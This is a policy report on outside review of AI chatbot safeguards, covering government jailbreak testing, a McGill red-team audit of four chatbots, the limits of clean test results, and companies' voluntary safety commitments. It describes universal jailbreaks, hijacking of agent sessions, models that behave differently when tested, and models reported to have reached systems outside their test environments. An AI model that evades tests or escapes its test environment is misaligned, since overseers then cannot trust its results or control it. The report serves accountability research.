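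Privacy is the most serious objection to showing reviewers users' chats. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, and some might stop asking for help if they knew that officials could read what they wrote. Removing names from a sample is only a partial solution, because whether a threat is credible often depends on other details that identify people, such as the school, the date and the intended victim. If the company deletes those too, the reviewer can't judge its decision about the threat. A better arrangement would let a few vetted reviewers read complete cases on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions.

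Software may eventually help too. UK AISI and Anthropic have tried a system from OpenMined, a privacy technology group, that protects both sides' material during a test. Brundage and colleagues reported, however, that it had run only on small systems not in public use.

Some companies may be legally unable to show conversations voluntarily, even in a well-designed reading room. A regulator's order can give a company a lawful reason to disclose personal data, but a request without legal force may not. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold totals, however. OpenAI could report how many accounts its software flagged, how many of those its staff dismissed and how long each decision took without exposing anyone. OpenAI did not explain its refusal in British Columbia, so it is unclear whether privacy was the reason.

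Trade secrets are a weaker obstacle for a confidential review. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given governments classifier prototypes and internal rules on dangerous requests, which would be valuable to a competitor or an attacker. A referral threshold has less commercial value. The reviewer's copy should be kept secret, because publishing the threshold in full might help a dangerous user stay just below it. The algorithms that OpenAI and Canada were still discussing in April 2026 are more sensitive and well suited to on-site inspection. Companies buying a rival already examine its confidential information in "clean rooms", using staff who take no part in decisions where that information would give the buyer an unfair advantage.

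Lawsuits are harder to deal with. OpenAI faces dozens of claims over Tumbler Ridge, and its lawyers would worry that a reviewer's critical report could become evidence for the victims. If OpenAI showed a government its legal advice, it could also lose the right to keep that advice from the people suing it. Having reviewers read documents on site would reduce the number of copies, but they would still write down what they found, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't stop a court from demanding documents.

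The threat is smaller for the original records. Plaintiffs can already ask a court for the case file from June 2025, whether or not a reviewer has read it. An outside review can even help a careful company, since evidence that it followed good practice may support its defence. Brundage and colleagues proposed limited legal protection for good-faith audits. This could ease the problem, but victims would reasonably object if it hid evidence of negligence. A reviewer without legal powers cannot grant that protection, so the problem may remain until a legislature acts.

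Another country's laws can block a reviewer's access even when the company is willing to grant it. Export controls may limit what foreign nationals can see, even at the company's American offices. Rules on moving personal data abroad can also restrict access, though inspectors may avoid some of them by travelling to where the data is held.

Companies can withhold models from a voluntary reviewer, as Britain found in September 2026. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had not given UK AISI its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release, the first time it had left the institute out of such tests. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would be able to review the most advanced models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).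 The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic. Ticong found the decision puzzling because the institute had been able to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organisations.

Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies", according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times'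 *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Joint reviews could get around some of these restrictions by having American officials handle the material their foreign colleagues may not see. But the reported request concerned new models before release, so it would not explain a refusal to show Canadian reviewers how OpenAI handled a Canadian user's account. OpenAI could show them such records in a supervised room in Ottawa if privacy law allowed it.

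## Do government tests find weaknesses, and are they fixed?

In the four best-documented cases, British and American government testers found serious weaknesses in safeguards, and the companies say they fixed most of them, once within a day. People outside the companies have confirmed far fewer of these fixes. Nearly all the published tests concern biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they provide little evidence about safeguards against self-harm or shootings.

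### What the testers found

The fastest repair followed US CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. According to OpenAI, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more analysis they built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

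This is the clearest example of a voluntary review leading to a change. US CAISI reported new flaws and OpenAI fixed them at once, so OpenAI would probably not have made the same change that day without the report. But it was an easy case, because everyone agrees that a stranger should not be able to take over a user's session. A software patch can't settle disagreements about what a chatbot should say, such as how much it should say about a past massacre.

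UK AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. From May to August 2025, its testers attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting an AI system to answer a wide range of requests it is supposed to refuse. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI closed gaps that let harmful material pass without triggering its moderation system, corrected faults in its policy enforcement and retrained some of its classifiers.

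The number of reports is a poor measure of how much danger the public was in. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the testers' special access. Fixing these weaknesses is still worthwhile, since an attacker might eventually find them too, but the fixes may not have prevented any misuse.

Both institutes also spent about a year testing Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen conversations with Claude for jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic described five kinds of finding, including several universal jailbreaks. It patched some of the weaknesses and improved its detection of others. One jailbreak revealed a class of problems, so the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that single attack. When Anthropic published its account in September 2025, it was still using the most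 recent jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

In 2026 UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is available to the public in ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the jailbreak also worked when the model was carrying out multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times.

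### Who checked the repairs

Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have confirmed the GPT-5.5 repair. According to The Decoder, UK AISI wanted to check the final version of the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented it from establishing how well they worked. The updates may have been effective, but UK AISI could not tell the public whether they had fixed the serious weakness it found in a very widely used product.

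The best-confirmed repairs are from the summer of 2025, because UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds, with UK AISI attacking a prototype, OpenAI strengthening it and UK AISI attacking again. By the end, UK AISI thought the complete system was substantially stronger and that finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques. However, only OpenAI has published this judgement. In its own short post, UK AISI referred readers to the companies for details and gave no before-and-after figures.

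The other two cases are less certain. In its account of the ChatGPT Agent flaws, OpenAI did not say whether US CAISI repeated its attack after the fix. Anthropic kept giving the institutes newer versions of its classifiers, so they could have checked the earlier repairs, but the company reported no results from such a check. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* covered both companies' disclosures but took its account of the tests mainly from their posts, so it is not independent evidence that the repairs worked.

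OpenAI also checks its own repairs. In July 2026, it said that when someone reports a GPT-5.6 jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, reduces the weakness and tests again. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer worked. Rerunning old attacks is good practice because an update can undo an earlier repair, but it would not reveal a close variant that still works. A better check is to have the people who found the weakness look for a new way past the safeguards, and to measure how much longer it takes them.

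### Are safeguards getting harder to defeat?

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to get past them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has the latest overall figures and compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. A novice would probably need far longer. When the UK government announced the report, it said "huge strides are being made".

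Safeguards did improve, but the 40-fold figure covers only two unnamed systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. Testers broke the first system quickly because they could use a publicly known weakness, whereas they had to invent an attack on the second. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from blocking known jailbreaks. The testers eventually broke the second system too. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

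Progress was much slower outside biology, where UK AISI often found safeguards far easier to get around. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI concluded that resistance depended mostly on how much effort a company put into its defences.

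The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours in the report come from tests of different systems and different harms, so they don't show that progress had stopped. Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure as testers automate their attacks. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a technique, an expert might need less time to break a safeguard even if it was as strong as before.

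*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured the safeguards of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but an attacker could get this help from xAI's Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. So even in the areas that governments test most, a user's protection in July 2026 still depended heavily on which company's chatbot they used.

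### Which harms the tests cover

The four cases above covered biological misuse, cyberattacks, jailbreaks in general and the security of an AI agent. Most of the tests in UK AISI's blog posts up to 26 October 2026 similarly deal with cyber capabilities, biology, or AI agents that act against instructions. None of the posts' titles or summaries describes a test of how a consumer chatbot's safeguards respond to a suicidal user, a child or someone planning a shooting. UK AISI or another government may have run such tests without announcing them on the blog.

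Some of the institute's work concerns more everyday harms. It has studied how well chatbots persuade people, whether they say they are AI when asked, and how a user's phrasing affects sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It has also worked with the government and outside experts on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. UK AISI lists randomised trials of emotional dependence among its methods, and reported that more than a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. These trials measure how a chatbot affects its users, so they could show that a problem exists, but it would take a separate test to find out whether a company's safeguard against it works.

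The method used to test safeguards against biological weapons would not transfer easily to cases like Tumbler Ridge or to suicidal users. UK AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break the company's own policies. In the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI supplied the list of malicious requests. This works when the policy is sound and only its enforcement needs testing, but after Tumbler Ridge the policy itself was in doubt. A suicidal user is not an attacker, and a chatbot can fail that person without revealing forbidden information, for example by agreeing for weeks that nobody would miss them. Testers would have to judge whether the chatbot noticed the danger and how it responded over a long conversation.

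For now, much of the evidence on these harms comes from the companies. Based on its own testing, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to requests for help planning a violent attack, and that it applies its limits for users under 18 more consistently.

### The McGill audit of four chatbots

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested harms closer to those that worry parents and police, without asking the companies for special access. In May and June 2026, the researchers, from McGill University, attacked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. They used the list of harms in Bill C-34, the online safety bill that Canada's government introduced that June. The tests covered help with making fake intimate images of real people, bullying of children, encouragement of children to harm themselves, hatred, violence and terrorism. The researchers left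 out the seventh harm on the list, child sexual abuse material, for legal reasons.

The audit used 10 harmful goals, such as getting detailed suicide methods for someone who appeared to be a teenager. For each goal, an attacking AI model held conversations of up to 20 turns with the chatbot, usually three in English and three in French. A second AI model, from a company whose products were not in the audit, scored how convincing and specific each reply was. An attack succeeded only if a reply scored highly on both. Human editors checked the scored conversations and found few errors.

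Of 420 attacks, 145 succeeded, or about one in three. That is not how often ordinary users get harmful answers, because the attacking model imitated a determined person with some knowledge of how to get around refusals. The average also hides large differences between products. Steel and colleagues tested three of them both as the public app and through the developer interface. Each percentage below is the share of 60 attacks that succeeded:

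| Product | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public interface at the time | 5% |

If the developer interfaces are left out, the four apps failed in about 29 percent of attacks.

The policy memo accompanying the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* describes a "fortyfold gap between products". This figure compares Gemini's consumer app, which failed 40 times in 60, with Claude's developer interface, which failed once. One more failure by Claude would have cut the gap to twentyfold. Among the apps alone, Gemini failed about 13 times as often as Meta AI. That difference is still very large, and it supports the memo's main argument that a user's level of protection is largely the company's choice.

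Claude's model refused most requests by itself. Meta AI relied on a classifier that blocked the conversation in 87 percent of attacks, often at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. Gemini's app seemed to add almost no protection beyond the model's own. The audit did not measure how often the chatbots refused reasonable requests, so a chatbot that refused most of them could still have scored very well.

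ChatGPT's app did better than its developer interface, but the researchers could not tell whether OpenAI's extra safeguards or a change of model made the difference. The app mostly ran a smaller model than the one they tested through the interface, and occasionally a more powerful one. They also reached the developer interfaces through an intermediary company, which may have affected the results. A government reviewer with OpenAI's cooperation could settle the question by testing the same model with and without the app's safeguards.

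Safeguards also varied by harm. ChatGPT's app helped with fake intimate images in all six attempts, though only in limited ways, such as pointing to tools. Harmful answers about self-harm were rarer but more dangerous, since a user could act on some of them directly. In 12 self-harm conversations with each app, Claude's offered a helpline or similar support 11 times, ChatGPT's six times and Gemini's five. In three conversations across the audit, the chatbot offered support but still produced the harmful content.

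Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated all the developer-interface tests on it. The overall failure rate changed little, from 58 to 62 percent, but the results for particular harms changed much more. Successful self-harm attacks fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, and the new model offered support far more often. Successful attacks asking for bullying messages rose from 1 of 6 to all 6. These groups are small, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain. Still, a reviewer who had approved the old model's handling of bullying would have been wrong about the new one within weeks.

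### What a clean test proves

Even if a government tests a chatbot 3,000 times and never gets a harmful answer, the chatbot may still be unsafe.

Let *p* be the chance that a single test produces a failure. If the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result, with no failures in *n* tests, is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls as *p* rises, so a clean result is evidence that *p* is low. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

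With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. That result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 harmful answers in a million risky conversations. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the government would need three million clean tests.

A million risky conversations is not many for a popular chatbot. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to figures that Steel and colleagues collected. If one in 900 of them had a risky conversation, there would be a million such conversations in a week.

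Even the bound of one in 1,000 is too low if the tests resemble each other. If the 3,000 tests are 100 rewordings of each of 30 situations, and all the rewordings of a situation succeed or fail together, the government has in effect run only 30 tests. The upper bound is then about 10 percent. Scoring mistakes can also raise the bound. If the scoring model overlooks half of all harmful answers, the true bound doubles.

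If a chatbot gives no harmful answers in a few tests of one situation, that is weak evidence that it is safe in that situation. The McGill researchers repeated most of their attacks, and in 27 percent of the combinations of product, language and goal, some attempts succeeded while others failed. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer a third of the time will pass three tests in a row about 30 percent of the time. Some of the variation came from the attacking model, which wrote new messages each time, but real users also phrase things differently.

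The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what users will do. Adversarial users break that assumption because they keep trying after a refusal and share what works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one wording in 5,000 defeats a chatbot's safeguards. A random set of 3,000 tests has a 55 percent chance of including none of those wordings. If somebody then posts one online, people use it in 1 percent of the million risky conversations, and it always works, the chatbot gives 10,000 harmful answers, 10 times the calculated upper bound. This is why UK AISI's experts search for a universal jailbreak instead of sampling requests at random. Their method is better at finding the worst weakness, but it does not measure how often ordinary users get harmful answers, so a review of a consumer chatbot needs both kinds of test.

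The model may also behave differently during tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A chatbot that behaves more carefully during tests could pass all 3,000 trials and still fail when the public uses it. Testing with realistic conversations in the ordinary app reduces this problem but may not remove it.

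Finally, as the Gemini comparison shows, the bound applies only to the version the government tested. A government would have to repeat its tests after every major change, including changes the company does not announce. A basic check need not cost much. The McGill team spent about $42 on outside model fees for the whole audit, using free accounts for the apps and a university computer for the attacking model. Opening enough accounts was harder, because the companies try to block automated users. A cooperating company could solve that by providing test accounts, as long as it treated them like any other user's.

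## Do AI companies keep the promises they make to governments?

AI companies keep some of their promises to governments, but outsiders often can't tell which. In the most detailed study so far, researchers looked for public evidence that 16 companies had done what they promised the White House in 2023, and found it for about half of the promised actions on average. Several leading developers have since weakened promises about when they would stop work on a dangerous model. A voluntary review usually ends in promises too, like those OpenAI made to Canada, so this record suggests how reliable they are likely to be.

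### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing systems before release, partly with independent experts. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said the administration would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" and pursue legislation.

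Nobody set up a way to check whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues called this a key design flaw. Their study was the first comprehensive check of the companies' compliance.

The researchers drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the eight commitments. They then searched what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as policies, research papers and model cards (summaries of a model's abilities, limits and tests). They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

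The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

### How one promise became a score

In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", who deal with harmful uses of a product. They also commit to advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues drew four indicators from these promises.

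For the indicator "Empower trust and safety teams", the study set two conditions. The company had to identify such a team explicitly, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Two researchers scored each company separately and supported each score with a source and a quotation. When they disagreed, the whole group discussed the case and settled on a score. Before discussion, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the study's 480 scores, or about 76 percent.

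Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their preparations for launching a model, and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The other 14 companies, including OpenAI, scored zero. Each indicator counts for one-thirtieth of the total, so the missing point lowered OpenAI's score by about three percentage points.

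This indicator is the most relevant to the dispute over whether anyone at OpenAI overruled its investigators in the Tumbler Ridge case, but the zero doesn't support either side. OpenAI's safety staff may have had plenty of authority that the company never described publicly, and a company that published an impressive description could still overrule its staff in a difficult case.

That limit applies to nearly the whole study, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A low score can therefore mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. Reviewers with access to internal records could determine which was true.

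### Which promises did the companies keep best?

The scores varied more between commitments than the overall average suggests:

| Commitment | Average score (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society, protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information with other companies and governments | 53% |
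| Test systems by attacking them, internally and with outsiders | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Keep model weights secure | 17% or 23% |

The promise to mark AI-generated content scored highest partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received full marks by default. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84 percent, which was still the highest average for any commitment.

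Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The study gives two averages for this commitment because it scores Palantir, a data analysis company, inconsistently. Palantir gets zero in the text, which makes the average 17 percent, but full marks in the detailed results, which makes it 23 percent. The overall average across commitments rounds to 53 percent either way. Companies have a reason to say little about their security, since a full description could help a thief.

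Vague promises were easier to keep. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only seven earned the point for belonging to a forum that actually shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their testing agreements with the institute.

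The promise to protect children was so broad that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that undermined it. Meta received the point for working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI also received the point, but neither company's point measures how well a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager.

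Some companies were also generous in judging whether they had kept their promises. Meta counted public documents about its models as sharing information with others, but the researchers required more than public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. The page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that the company has kept its promises.

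### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The list overlapped with the White House's but added companies from other countries, such as Mistral in France and Zhipu.ai in China. Each company promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would identify and address severe risks. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds set in advance.

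More than a year after the deadline, some signatories still had no adequate framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers seven of the 16 signatories. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated their frameworks. Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) had none, and the index urged Mistral to publish a full one. Even a published framework may not affect a company's decisions. The index found no procedure at xAI that tied the decision to release a model to whether it had breached the company's risk thresholds.

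Companies have held to their promise to stop less firmly than to their promise to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies argue that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But a company that can rewrite its thresholds can avoid ever breaking them, so anyone tracking the promise has to compare the current version with the original.

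The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later, and critics said the card lacked detail. Google had explained the delay by saying the first release was experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had examined the model.

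Both sides could find support in the commitments. Signatories had promised to be open about how they assessed risks, and millions of people can use an "experimental" model as easily as a finished one. But the commitments set no deadline for reporting on an individual model and allowed companies to withhold some sensitive information. Google may well have tested Gemini carefully before releasing it, but the critics' main complaint was that the public could not check this when the model came out. Requiring a report on the day of public release would have prevented most of the dispute.

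A promise is easier to track when a company has to hand something over. In 2023 leading developers pledged to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models. According to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024), Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had allowed tests beforehand. The institute could tell whether it had received a model without relying on OpenAI's account, but the public could not, because neither side had disclosed it.

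### What the 2026 safety index measures

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 index, published in July, grades nine companies on much more than their promises to governments. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

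No company got a B overall. These are the overall grades and those for the two areas most relevant to consumer chatbots and public promises:

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | F | F | D |
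| DeepSeek | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, OpenAI's grade had fallen from C+ and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's had risen from D to D+.

The index has some advantages over the White House study. It is more recent and uses evidence from outside the companies, and the institute also asks the companies about matters they have not made public. The experts can grade a good safety framework above a poor one, whereas a yes-or-no indicator scores both the same. But each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't recalculate a C+ from the evidence or see whether the experts disagreed.

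A grade for "current harms" covers more than how safe a company's chatbot is. Four of the nine indicators are standard safety tests, and others cover watermarking, user privacy, military work and responses to major incidents. A company can lose marks for its defence contracts even if its chatbot treats vulnerable users well. The McGill audit measured something much narrower and ranked the companies differently. Meta AI's app resisted the audit's attacks far better than Gemini's did, yet Google DeepMind has the better grade for current harms.

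The information-sharing grade covers promises more directly, since one of its ten indicators concerns the Seoul commitments. Others concern the G7's voluntary reporting scheme and the European Union's code of practice for AI. But the grade also depends on whether a company answered the institute's own survey and endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so it partly measures how far the company cooperates with the institute or shares its concerns.

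Despite these weaknesses, the index is good evidence that companies' behaviour can differ from their promises. The Future of Life Institute compared what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

### The White House accord of September 2026

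On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that three of the six companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

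The accord sets out four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it reveals. An independent outside auditor should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

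Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", but David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

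The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced some after its AI task force met the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

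Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that sign them and allow the public to check them. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in the first two respects. In January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are, which is a much clearer test than whether they have "empowered" a team. The accord also covers a narrower subject, the training and use of the most advanced models. In 2023, companies that mostly did not develop models were asked to protect model weights.

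The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, however, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet every December deadline and still have no completed audit a year later. The published terms also don't specify what the auditors must be allowed to see or how good the "minimum" standards must be.

The accord has made less progress on public checking. It provides for auditors to look for failures, and the government has a task force to follow up. Neither existed in 2023. But the auditors report to the company's board, and neither the accord, as Mascellino described it, nor the December deadlines require anyone to publish the results or send them to the government. If an auditor found serious failures and the board did nothing, the public might never learn of it.

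The accord would also do little for a review of consumer safeguards, because the risks it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. An auditor could follow the accord without reading a company's referral threshold or testing how its chatbot treats children.

### Would the companies have acted anyway?

A company that keeps its promises may have already planned to do what it promised. For example, all 16 companies in the White House study reported on what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces. Companies that want customers will describe their products' abilities even without a government request.

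The companies that scored well also differed from the rest in other ways. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspected that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the others. The forum's guidance on carrying out voluntary commitments may have helped, but its members are among the largest and richest AI developers, with more safety staff and more to report. Attributing the whole difference to the commitments or the forum would mean crediting them with results that these companies would have had anyway, an error known as a selection effect.

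To estimate the effect of a promise, researchers would need scores from before and after it, both for companies that signed and for similar companies that didn't. In a hypothetical case, signatories' scores rise from 40 to 70 percent, while the other companies' scores rise from 30 to 55 percent. The signatories gained 30 points and the others gained 25 without a promise, so the promise might account for the five-point difference. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so their results can't be used to make this estimate.

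The accord will be just as hard to assess. According to The News International, draft state and federal rules already included outside audits and internal controls before the companies signed, so a company that hires an auditor might be preparing for a law. OpenAI began its pilot with four outside assessors in November, after the accord but before the White House set a deadline. If OpenAI names one of them as its auditor, it may meet the deadline without changing its plans, though the accord could have prompted the pilot.

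Wang and colleagues proposed that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, which would make it easier to judge whether they had kept it. The report would list what the company had done about each commitment and which of those actions it would not have taken otherwise. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate how much the promise had changed, but an auditor could compare their claims with budgets and plans written before they signed.

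## What have voluntary programmes achieved in other industries?

Voluntary programmes in other industries have often achieved less than their organisers reported, because many members would have improved anyway. The same selection effect makes it hard to judge what the AI companies' promises to the White House achieved. For example, if factories in a hypothetical pollution programme cut their emissions by 30 percent while similar factories outside it cut theirs by 25 percent, the programme accounts for at most 5 of those 30 percentage points. Cheaper technology, new laws or lower output could explain the rest.

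Comparisons between a programme's members and other companies depend heavily on how similar the companies are. The American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, says its members' employee safety record in 2024 was more than four times better than the average for American manufacturing, and almost three times better than that of the chemical industry as a whole. The gap might be smaller still in a comparison with chemical companies of the same size.

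Comparing similar plants before and after a programme accounts for differences that researchers can measure, such as size and industry, but not for a company's undisclosed plans for new equipment, which can make the programme look more effective than it is. A simple comparison can also make a useful programme look ineffective if the dirtiest companies join because they need good publicity or because cleaning up is hardest for them.

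### The 33/50 programme for toxic chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme in 1991 to cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. The agency wrote to the heads of about 8,000 companies, and roughly 1,300 joined. According to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011), members got certificates and good publicity. They did not have to set a numerical target, and they faced no penalty for dropping out.

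The EPA reported that emissions had halved by 1994, a year early. But the programme measured cuts from 1988, so those made in the three years before it began counted towards the goal. Resources for the Future's *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes the programme as a result of companies' growing inclination to act voluntarily. If so, many members would probably have cut their emissions even if the EPA had not written to them.

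Researchers have disagreed for two decades about how much the EPA's 33/50 programme reduced toxic releases. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied companies in the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. After correcting for which companies joined, they found that membership reduced releases by a statistically significant amount. In a review of the evidence, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016) reported that the gains still fell short of the programme's overall goals.

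In *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, Gamper-Rabindran (2006) compared plants across several industries. In most of these industries, membership in the program did not lower toxic releases.

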